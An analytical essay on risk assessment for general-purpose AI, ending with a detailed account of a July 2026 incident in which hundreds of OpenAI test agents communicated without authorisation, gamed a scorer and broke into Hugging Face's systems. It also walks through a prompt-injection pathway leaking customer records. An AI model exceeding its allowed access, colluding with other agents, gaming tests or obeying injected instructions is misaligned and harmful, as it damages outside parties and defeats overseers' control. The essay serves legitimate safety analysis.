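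The company could add a filter that blocks other subjects. Suppose one message in 20 is off the subject and the filter misses one in 100 of those. The chatbot would then give an answer outside its intended use to one message in 2,000. This is a good estimate of P1, but nobody knows P2, because the answer might concern a holiday or a dangerous mixture of pills. Setting P2 to one would assume that every such answer hurts somebody, which is far too pessimistic. Judging by severity alone is not much better. The worst possible answer could kill, so every unlisted subject would go into the highest class, and the company would have the same trouble setting priorities as the developer of the server-managing agent.

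Blocking a message can also be harmful. A lift can usually stop safely when something goes wrong, but a chatbot that refuses to discuss chest pain may leave a patient waiting when they should call an ambulance. A fixed reply with emergency numbers would be safer than a refusal, though it would not suit everyone.

A more drastic solution is to have the model read the patient's message and choose one of 200 answers approved by a pharmacist, instead of writing its own. Patients could still type anything, but the pharmacist could consider who might be harmed by receiving each answer, which would be tedious but possible to finish. "Take your next dose at the usual time" would be dangerous for somebody who had just described an overdose. The hazard list would become manageable without any change to the model, because the company had restricted what the model could say. That restriction would also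 remove much of what makes a chatbot useful.

Generality therefore seems to be the main cause of the difficulty, if it means what a system can do rather than what its maker says it is for. For a pump, the two are nearly the same, because a pump can only push fluid. But a chatbot labelled for one purpose can still do other things.

Machine learning still makes a general-purpose tool harder to check for a particular use. Like a language model, a spreadsheet program is general, and nobody could list every harm that might come from using one. But a hospital that uses a spreadsheet to calculate doses can read the formula and check it for that purpose. Under ISO 14971, a company that gives somebody else's device a new intended use and sells it under its own name likewise takes over the manufacturer's duties. With a language model, the hospital or company has no formula to read. It can only test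 the model's answers, and the supplier may change the model afterwards.

The most general chatbots mostly escape this kind of assessment because their developers don't present them as medical devices. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair said the 2025 meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* notes that the agency does not regulate most of the AI mental health tools on offer. The maker of a regulated therapy device would have to treat a message from a person in crisis as foreseeable. An ordinary chatbot might receive the same message, but it has no medical intended use from which an assessor could start a list.

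## Probabilistic risk assessment applied to general-purpose AI

Assessors of a general-purpose chatbot need to list its failures without an intended use to start from. Jackson and colleagues (2026), reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, conclude that classical probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) fits such systems poorly unless it is heavily adapted. Several groups have tried to adapt it, and others have looked for methods that require a much shorter list of failures.

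### Why the usual method fits badly

Jackson and colleagues consider only catastrophes: AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-assisted development of weapons of mass destruction, and some ways people might lose control of an AI system. Even within those limits, they see three differences between AI and older dangerous technologies. An AI system's abilities are open-ended, so new kinds of failure can keep appearing. A better model can suddenly change the probability of a harm after analysts have estimated it. The outcome also depends on what people do with the system. A model that can write malicious software harms nobody until an attacker uses it against a vulnerable target, so Jackson and colleagues call this ability a source of risk rather than a risk in itself.

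Of these, only the open-ended abilities make the list of harms incomplete. Sudden improvement and dependence on people make the estimated probabilities of listed harms wrong, and older industries have faced both problems. Boeing's severity class for MCAS depended on what pilots would do, and the Shuttle's risk jumped when NASA changed the way it applied foam. Both problems are worse for AI, but neither shows that the harms can't be listed.

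Language models are also difficult to assess because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. Engineers cannot follow the reasoning inside the model to check the answer, whereas an inspector can at least take apart a reactor valve that has failed.

Analysts model only a few scenarios because nobody can model them all. The workshop's discussions suggested that many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds on the risk. Jackson and colleagues add that there is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where analysts have detailed catalogues of attacks. As in the sum for the lift, an upper bound on R, the total probability of serious harm, requires a limit on r, the unlisted remainder. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a lower bound can help a developer decide which of two safeguards to build first but is less suited to setting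 a threshold or showing that a system is safe.

Checking the estimates is just as hard. An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. The workshop did not resolve this, though it produced some partial checks. Analysts can vary the inputs and see whether the answer changes much. They can also test one step in an experiment, for example by giving novices access to an AI model and measuring how much better they do at a hacking exercise. Because these checks only examine inputs and steps already in the model, they can expose a bad estimate but cannot reveal a missing scenario.

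Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several risk models on different assumptions and comparing the results, as climate scientists do. They argue that agreement among the models should raise confidence in the estimate. This is reasonable for errors that differ between models. But analysts who read the same reports and consult the same experts will probably leave out the same scenarios, and their models may then agree on a figure that is too low. Similarly, an airliner's three attitude displays can all fail at once if they share one power supply.

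*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, written by 29 researchers and published by the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative in February 2026, reaches similar conclusions about the field. The two papers are not independent, because four people worked on both. *Open Problems* divides risk identification into finding the sources of risk and then finding the events, safeguards and consequences that could follow from them. Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems and deal with narrow ones. The paper also warns that an area with few entries on its list of open problems is not necessarily well understood, since people may know too little about it to say what the problems are. Similarly, an assessor may find few hazards in a new AI system because the system is poorly understood.

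### Searching for hazards by aspect

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a detailed adaptation of the method. They call it PRA for AI and supply a spreadsheet that leads assessors through it. An assessment goes roughly like this:

1. Describe the AI system and choose a period, such as one year.
2. Take the next "aspect" of the system from a fixed taxonomy.
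3. Think of ways in which that aspect could lead to harm, and write each one down as a chain of steps, called a risk pathway.
4. Grade the severity of the outcome on a six-level scale.
5. Estimate the probability of each step, combine them and place the result in a band.
6. Look up the risk level, from 0 to 9, for that severity and probability.
7. Repeat until every aspect has had its turn.

PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* has four categories, divided into 61 aspects. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is its knowledge of dangerous subjects, such as biology. Affordances are what its surroundings let it do, for instance through access to tools or a network. Impact domains are what might be harmed, from one person's body to the biosphere.

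Assessors imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else about the system unchanged, and ask what harm would become possible. They also consider two opposite kinds of hazard, since the system may fail at something useful or succeed at something harmful. A fault tree of broken parts would miss the second kind, as it missed the car that braked for a photograph of a cyclist. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the second kind to cause the larger harms, especially when a system plans very well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan.

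The severity scale covers money, jobs, the environment and other kinds of damage as well as deaths:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Example of similar severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A bad crash involving several cars |
| 2 | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3 | 700 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6 | 500 million | A third world war |

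All the figures for deaths except the first come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding the result: 21, 21 × 34, 21 × 34 × 55, and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues chose a sequence that grows this fast because harm from AI could spread from a local incident to the whole world. The exact thresholds are arbitrary, as are the boundaries between severity classes in other industries.

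The probability bands are each a factor of ten wide, from "1 in 10 or more" down to "between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million". The last band is for anything impossible or rarer than 1 in a trillion. No band covers the range between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so an assessor could not record a probability of one in a billion. This may be an oversight, but it would rarely matter, because nobody has the evidence to support such an estimate for a general-purpose AI system.

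### A risk pathway worked through

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate a pathway with an AI agent that looks up information in a store of documents and can add new ones. They give it no probabilities or severity level, so the figures here are invented. Suppose an insurance company uses such an agent to answer customers' emails. The assessor starts from an aspect called "autonomous data management" and works forwards, as in an event tree:

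| Step | Probability within a year, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| An attacker sends the company a document containing hidden instructions | 1 in 10 |
| The agent adds the document to its store | 1 in 2 |
| The agent retrieves it while answering an ordinary question | 1 in 5 |
| The agent obeys the instructions and emails customers' records to the attacker | 3 in 10 |

Multiplying the four gives 3 in 1,000, which is in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the leak would cost between $10 million and $200 million, its severity is level 1, and the look-up table gives a risk level of 3 out of 9.

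Some of these figures could come from tests such as red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a case in which red teamers get past a safety filter 30% of the time. Wisakanto and colleagues would treat that rate as partial evidence for one step, after considering how closely the test resembled real use. Estimates for other steps, such as whether anyone will attack the company at all, depend mainly on judgement. If all four estimates were three times too high, their product would be 81 times too high and the correct band would be two lower.

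The assessor then works backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree, and asks what else could let a customer's records reach a stranger. The agent might confuse two customers with the same name and send one of them the other's file. An employee might paste one of the agent's answers, private details included, into a public web page. An assessor who only worked forwards from the document store could easily miss these pathways, because they don't begin with a hidden instruction. Working in both directions is a sensible precaution and adds little effort once the harm is written down.

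The finished spreadsheet shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the highest level because averaging would let many mild risks hide a severe one. But the highest level doesn't reflect how many risks there are. An agent with fifty independent pathways like this one would have about a 14% chance of at least one such leak in a year, but it would get the same overall grade as an agent with one pathway. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the difference. Still, nobody can compare the overall grade with a target for R, because the grade isn't a total.

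### A complete list or an orderly one

Wisakanto and colleagues write that it is impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, and they describe their method as a structured sampling of hazards. This raises the question of how much the structure improves on unstructured sampling.

As headings, the 61 aspects may come close to covering everything, since any harm has to involve something the system can do and somebody or something that suffers. The 1975 reactor study also had a complete set of headings, but its analysts could work from them to the pipes and valves of a particular power station. "Autonomous data management" has no such parts list, so assessors have to think of hazards like the poisoned document themselves. Wisakanto and colleagues give examples in the two lowest levels of the taxonomy, which contain the actual hazards, and tell assessors to add their own.

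Combinations of aspects make the search much longer, because the 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs and 35,990 groups of three. The more thorough versions of the method include a review of pairs. For larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest relying on threats that people already know of or have imagined. In one of their examples, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system could together allow a sophisticated attack that no two of them would make possible. A company using an AI agent to manage its network would want the agent to have all three.

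The method also has no fixed rule for when assessors have considered enough scenarios under an aspect. They decide for themselves and record their reasons. Li and colleagues' test for AI coding agents has a stopping rule based on how often new kinds of failure turn up, but that rule works only for failures that occur during testing.

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an "ample buffer" for risks that nobody is aware of, but they don't say how large it should be, and the look-up table doesn't add one. NASA's margin for unknown and underappreciated hazards was crude, but engineers could use it in a calculation. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, on the PRA for AI project's own website, lists among the method's limitations that it may not adequately capture unforeseen risks and that ready-made categories may narrow assessors' thinking. The taxonomy could therefore lead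 assessors to overlook some risks even as it helps them notice others.

Wisakanto and colleagues compare nine approaches and rate PRA "high" for its coverage of threats to society, and none of the others above "medium". They are judging their own method, and the others, such as benchmarks and audits, mostly test for a few known dangers. PRA could deserve its rating and still leave out most of the risk. It seems that indexing by aspect makes the list orderly and probably longer, but does not put a bound on r.

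Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, nevertheless call PRA for AI a "robust and defensible" method. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that nobody can tell how much of the total risk a set of scenarios covers. "Defensible" is reasonable, because assessors have to write down assumptions that other people can challenge. Calling the method "robust" would require evidence that separate teams reach similar results, or that assessments have predicted real incidents. In 2025 PRA for AI was still distributing the spreadsheet as an early test version, and its planned additions included a detailed assessment of a foundation model, the kind of large model that chatbots run on.

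### Putting numbers on a chosen attack

Jackson and colleagues compare two other proposals, which estimate particular risks more precisely. The comparison shares authors with both proposals, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

In the scenario-based approach, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues introduced in 2025, analysts first pick representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. They estimate the damage without AI from historical data. Then they show experts how well an AI model does on relevant benchmarks, and ask how much this would help the attacker. The following figures, for one type of attack on small businesses, are invented:

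| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups using the attack | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 |
| Attempts that succeed | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $108 million |

AI therefore adds $88 million a year. In practice, experts give a spread of possible values for each line, and a computer draws thousands of combinations to produce a range for the total. For example, if the success rate with AI could be anywhere from 1% to 9%, that alone would put the annual damage between $36 million and $324 million.

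Such a range reflects the experts' uncertainty about this attack but leaves out every attack that nobody has modelled, so it can look more cautious than it is. Adding more experts may narrow the range, but the unmodelled attacks would still be missing from it.

A related group, led by Steve Barrett, has applied the approach to cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. In their models, AI increased the risk from every type of attack, though for different reasons. Using the catalogue saves analysts much of the work of listing attack methods, and its entries are well founded. But it is a record of past attacks, mostly by people, so it may be a poor guide to what an AI system would try. Jackson and colleagues report that no equivalent exists for biological or chemical weapons, harmful manipulation or loss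 of control, which are also the areas with the least history from which to build one.

As more attackers use AI, it is also getting harder to estimate the historical baseline, which is how much damage there would have been without AI. Reports of security incidents seldom record whether the attackers used it.

The steps of an attack are also unlikely to be independent, although most current risk models treat them as independent. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose an attack has three steps and an AI system has a one in ten chance of managing each. The attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts if the steps are independent, but once in ten if a single underlying skill decides all three. Analysts could estimate the connection between each pair of factors, but ten factors make 45 pairs, and there is little evidence about most of them.

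The second proposal, from Krystal Jackson and a partly different group in 2026, uses a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, and each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. Analysts can use it to decide whether a risk has crossed a threshold. In this invented example, the chance of a serious attack within a year depends on two things:

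| | Most targets have fixed the weakness (80% likely) | Most have not (20% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model can run the attack unaided (30% likely) | 5% | 40% |
| It cannot (70% likely) | 1% | 4% |

The four percentages, weighted by how likely each combination is, give a 4.7% chance of a serious attack. If tests show that the model can run the attack unaided, only the first row applies and the chance rises to 12%. A regulator with a threshold of 10% would have a reason to act, and could see that persuading more targets to fix the weakness would bring the risk back down.

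A Bayesian network shows clearly how evidence about an AI model should change a decision, which a bare benchmark score does not. But an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 entries. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent defenders who respond to an attack and attackers who then change their tactics.

The 12% covers only the causes included in the diagram. Analysts building Bayesian networks sometimes add a "leak" probability for causes they have left out. This is much the same as the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick suggested for reactors, and it raises the same problem of where to get the figure. Both approaches may help people decide what to do about a danger they have already recognised. When used to test whether a whole AI system meets a safety target, they have the same gap as a list of reactor accidents with no estimate for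 the missing ones.

### Limiting the use before listing the hazards

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, proposed in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that assessors should define an operational design domain, as carmakers do, before they look for hazards. She argued that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess them all, but that an assessor can examine one use under stated conditions.

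Suppose a hotel chain uses a language model only to translate guests' reviews, and staff read the translations. Hazards such as a mistranslated complaint about a gas leak are then fairly easy to list. The model's developer could not have listed them, because it didn't know about the hotel chain. Khlaaf's approach therefore gives much of the work to the customer, who knows the setting best but may know little about safety engineering. It also depends on the customer keeping to the stated use, which is easier if the software accepts only reviews.

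This answer is good for many ordinary products but much weaker for the catastrophes that Jackson and colleagues discuss, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to stay within an operational design domain. A developer that offers a general-purpose model to the public still has to consider what people could do with it outside any approved use.

### Guarding the AI system

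In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialise in the assurance of critical computer systems, argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of a component before they can trust it with people's safety. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts, called guards, that engineers can check by conventional means.

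For instance, a delivery drone might use a neural network to choose its route and a short conventional program to make it land if it leaves a permitted area. The program works regardless of why the network chose a bad route, so engineers don't need to list the network's possible mistakes. They still have to list the places where the drone must not go and the ways the program itself could fail, but this list is shorter, as it is with a reactor's containment building.

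Many guards cannot be this simple. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to recognise pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem and suggest ways to reduce how much such a guard must be trusted, including using several different methods of perception and very narrow operating conditions for each. The problem is harder for a chatbot, because a guard that can recognise dangerous answers, including ones that are dangerous only in combination, may be nearly as hard to check as the chatbot itself.

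The dependability approach suits AI agents better when the danger comes from an action. A bank could let an agent prepare payments but have an ordinary program refuse any payment above $1,000 and any after the tenth in a day. The agent could then lose the bank at most $10,000 a day through payments, whatever went wrong with it. The program would not need information about why the agent prepared a payment, but it would not prevent other harms, such as rude letters to customers.

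### Proving a limit on harm

Wisakanto and colleagues expect the most dependable assurances about advanced AI to be provable ones. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to get them in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three components:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification, which states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
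- A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proof may set an upper limit on a probability, which no list of scenarios can do by itself. Suppose an AI system controls the valves in a chemical plant. The specification requires the pressure in a tank to stay below ten bar, and the world model consists of equations for heat and flow. The verifier might prove that the chance of exceeding ten bar in a year is at most one in a billion. The proof would cover every sequence of valve movements the system could choose, including those no engineer had thought of.

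The proof alone still doesn't limit R. That limit has three parts:

R ≤ e + m + s

Here e is the limit in the proof, m is the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, and s is the probability of serious harm that the specification allows. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the equations overlook something important, such as corrosion in a pipe, the operator cannot claim a probability of serious harm much below one in 1,000 for the plant, however small e is. A leak of poisonous gas at normal pressure would satisfy the specification, so its probability counts towards s. The risk from unlisted failures is therefore now in m and s instead of in the AI system's behaviour.

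This is still progress for a chemical plant, because engineers have long studied heat and flow and can test the equations without running the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to represent uncertainty about itself, so that a proof would hold for a range of possible worlds. A wide enough range would make m small, but it would also make it harder to prove that anything useful is safe.

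Critics doubt that the method can extend much beyond such cases. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model of the physical world, not to the world itself, and that nobody can model or measure things like the human body in enough detail for strong guarantees. His objection is mainly to m. It is most convincing for harms that spread through biology or society, and least convincing for machines designed to be predictable.

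A general-purpose assistant would need a specification that covers any request. Such a specification can be short, for example "no answer contributes to more than fifty deaths". But to prove that the assistant meets it, the world model would have to predict what an unknown user will do after reading an answer.

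## Developers' lists of severe risks and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models don't have proofs of this kind. They name a few kinds of catastrophe rather than trying to list every failure, and they decide how capable a model would have to be to contribute to each. That level is called a capability threshold, and a developer whose model reaches it has to add safeguards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach is a rare chance to compare a developer's list with a real event.

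### The capabilities that OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on catastrophic risk at the time of the breach, starts from the belief that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework tracks three capabilities, each with two thresholds:

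| Capability | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work itself if connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
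| AI self-improvement | It helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | It fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 |

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. The framework did not yet specify the safeguards for Critical models, and it required OpenAI to stop developing any such model until the company had specified them. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also pointed out that these safeguards were missing.

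A capability threshold can rule out failures that nobody has listed. If a model cannot attack a well-defended network, it cannot cause any disaster that requires this ability, including those no assessor has imagined. In the sum used for the lift, this inability removes part of r, the unlisted remainder. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release.

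This protection disappears as models improve, and until then it depends on knowing the most a model can do. Tests show only what testers have managed to get a model to do. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since users may later find better ways to use it. A safety target needs an upper bound. Testing gives no such bound, and neither does adding up a lift's listed failures. For this reason, OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out.

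The framework also limits what can join the list. A tracked capability has to meet five criteria:

- Somebody can describe a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure it.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could do the same thing with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The first two criteria depend on what people understand and can test, so a danger could fail to meet them and still be enormous. Capabilities that don't meet all five criteria can go on a second list, for research. In 2025 this list contained an AI's ability to work for long periods without direction, deliberately do badly on tests, survive and copy itself without human help, undermine safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI put nuclear weapons there partly because they are physically difficult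 to build and the information needed to study the risk is secret. That secrecy is a good reason for a company not to run the tests, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* promised a continual search for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk". Under the 2025 version that replaced it, the company reviews its tracked categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant. Either procedure may add categories to the list, but neither limits how much the list omits.

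### The European list

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four systemic risks, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it meets the code and a Californian law, describes as follows:

- Cyber offence, meaning help with large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
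- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The code requires developers to look for systemic risks from their models beyond these four, and to set criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable. In this respect it resembles the medical-device standard.

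OpenAI's two documents cover many of the same models but list different risks. The European list includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI left persuasion out of the *Preparedness Framework* because it did not fit that document's definition of severe harm. The definitions also differ widely. The *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, so an accident that killed 500 people would meet its threshold but not the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold of "thousands". Here the choice of list determines whether a company has to assess a risk at all, although Kaplan and colleagues had thought it harmless in practice that different methods produce different sets of scenarios.

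Neither of OpenAI's documents states a maximum probability for any of these harms. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI's leaders advises on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of the three European risks other than manipulation, but it publishes no figures. It compares each model with three tiers of capability, then makes a "holistic judgment". The European code sets no maximum either. It calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues note, does not define the term.

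These documents therefore contain no probabilistic safety targets. Aviation regulators set a limit on how often a failure may occur, based on the harm it would do. OpenAI chooses a model's safeguards based on what the model can do, without requiring anyone to calculate how often those safeguards will fail. OpenAI's approach is closer to the FAA's development assurance for software.

### What happened at Hugging Face

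In early July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software supplied for the purpose. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI applied fewer safeguards than it does to its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that their main aim was to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

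The test unintentionally gave many of these agents tasks that could not be solved, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had reached an answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not improve their scores.

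The agents gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. Over the following days, other agents took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI's security staff noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected. METR's counts are approximate because three people had far too much material to read and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it.

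### The row an assessor could have written

Suppose that in June 2026 a careful assessor had drawn up a functional hazard assessment for OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The assessor could have stated this failure condition at a coarse or a fine level of description:

| | Coarse row | Fine row |
|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | An agent under test acts on computers outside the test | Hundreds of agents with separate tasks, many of them impossible, join forces and break into another company to learn how they will be scored |
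| Severity class | Anything from minor to catastrophic | Probably hazardous |
| Probability | Fairly high over a year of testing | A guess, perhaps 1 in 40,000 |

The coarse row would have been easy to write but hard to grade. Most of the cheating OpenAI had seen in its models was simple, such as finding an answer on a public website. An assessor who relied on that experience would have expected a spoiled test result and chosen "minor". The *Preparedness Framework* supports a much higher grade. It warns that a model able to get past containment or monitoring, and work for long periods without direction, could compromise OpenAI's ability to deal with all its other risks. Both grades would have been reasonable, because the row doesn't specify how many agents get out or what they do next. Boeing's description of the MCAS failure was too broad in the same way.

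The fine row is easier to grade. A break-in by hundreds of agents at a company that supplies many others is serious, but it is unlikely to kill thousands of people. The difficulty is its probability. With invented figures, the assessor might have multiplied four steps:

| Step | First guess | Guess after taking the warning signs into account |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find a way to communicate | 1 in 20 | Already happened |
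| They cooperate on something outside their tasks | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| They attack an outside company | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 |
| Hundreds of them join in | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| **All four** | **1 in 40,000** | **1 in 16** |

The second column uses information that some people at OpenAI already had. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The later steps also become more likely once the first has happened, because an agent that asks strangers for help with an impossible task will probably go further in other ways. An assessor who didn't know what the team had seen could have estimated 1 in 40,000 in good faith and left the row out because the risk seemed too unlikely to matter.

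The choice of unit also matters. Suppose each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out. With 20,000 agents, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one got out. Once the agents could communicate, all of them could use what one had discovered. Ordinary reliability calculations have no equivalent of this, because components such as pumps do not learn from each other's failures.

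The probability also depends on how the agents were set up. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. In that test, the model's tendency to attack could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. In the example, that would reduce each agent's chance of escape to one in a million, and the chance of at least one escape among 20,000 agents to about 2%. An entry that named only the model would have left out one of the largest influences on the result.

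### Whether OpenAI's list worked

There is a good case that OpenAI had foreseen this kind of event. The *Preparedness Framework* mentioned models getting past containment, and its research list included undermining safeguards. Two months before the breach, the *Frontier Governance Framework* gave "evading the controls of a model developer" as an example of loss of control and, because of that risk, extended the company's risk assessments to some internal uses of models. METR had recently documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

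OpenAI also had a suitable safeguard. It used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says that its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That claim may be a little generous, because the company had by then used hindsight to improve the monitors' ability to recognise this behaviour. Still, the problem seems to have been largely a failure to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or did not act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Similarly, before the Fukushima accident, the plant's owner had calculated a wave of about the right height but built nothing to stop it.

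The framework also had a weakness that a better list of hazards would not fix. Most of its safeguards applied only after tests had found that a model had reached a threshold, so the tests themselves could run without them. This model was for internal research, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The framework did require protection against misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, before any large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability. It is unclear whether a test of that capability would count as deployment.

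The opposing view is that OpenAI's list lacked the features that made the breach serious. OpenAI blames the breach on cheating for a higher score, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It had known about cheating for years. But when the *Preparedness Framework* discusses safeguards against AI systems that cause harm on their own, it describes "a misaligned model", in the singular. It comes close when it mentions models colluding with other models that are supposed to oversee them, but it does not mention hundreds of agents recruiting one another for a project that none of them had been given.

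The agents influenced one another's behaviour. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's computers because this was outside its task. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a deadline of six minutes, and the first took this as permission. Others refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. An assessor testing agents one at a time might have seen only the hesitation and concluded that they were fairly safe. Boeing's simulator tests were misleading for a similar reason, because they left out the other alerts.

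The first view better explains why nobody stopped the attack. Monitoring would probably have caught it early, and it was possible to see that the tests needed monitoring without predicting that many agents would cooperate. But the omissions matter more for a probabilistic target. Such a target needs a failure condition with a definite severity class, and the condition on OpenAI's list could have been anything from a spoiled test to a catastrophe. The list was good enough for choosing precautions but not for calculating whether the risk was acceptable.

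### OpenAI's changes after the breach

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This kind of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its recent models, uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

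The pause rule is useful against unlisted failures because staff can stop an agent without first understanding what it is doing. But the monitor still has to flag the behaviour as suspicious. Other changes deal with causes that are now known. For example, OpenAI is training agents to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible. The company accepts that future incidents may not resemble this one.

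OpenAI also promised to extend the *Preparedness Framework* to combine its safeguards for training and deployment. Two weeks later it was still using the existing thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI could no longer argue that its model was too weak to cause serious harm in that area, so it had to rely on safeguards instead.

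OpenAI went further on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on one of the most advanced ("frontier") models. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It admits that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The first guidelines cover training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they do not cover what happens once a model is in use.

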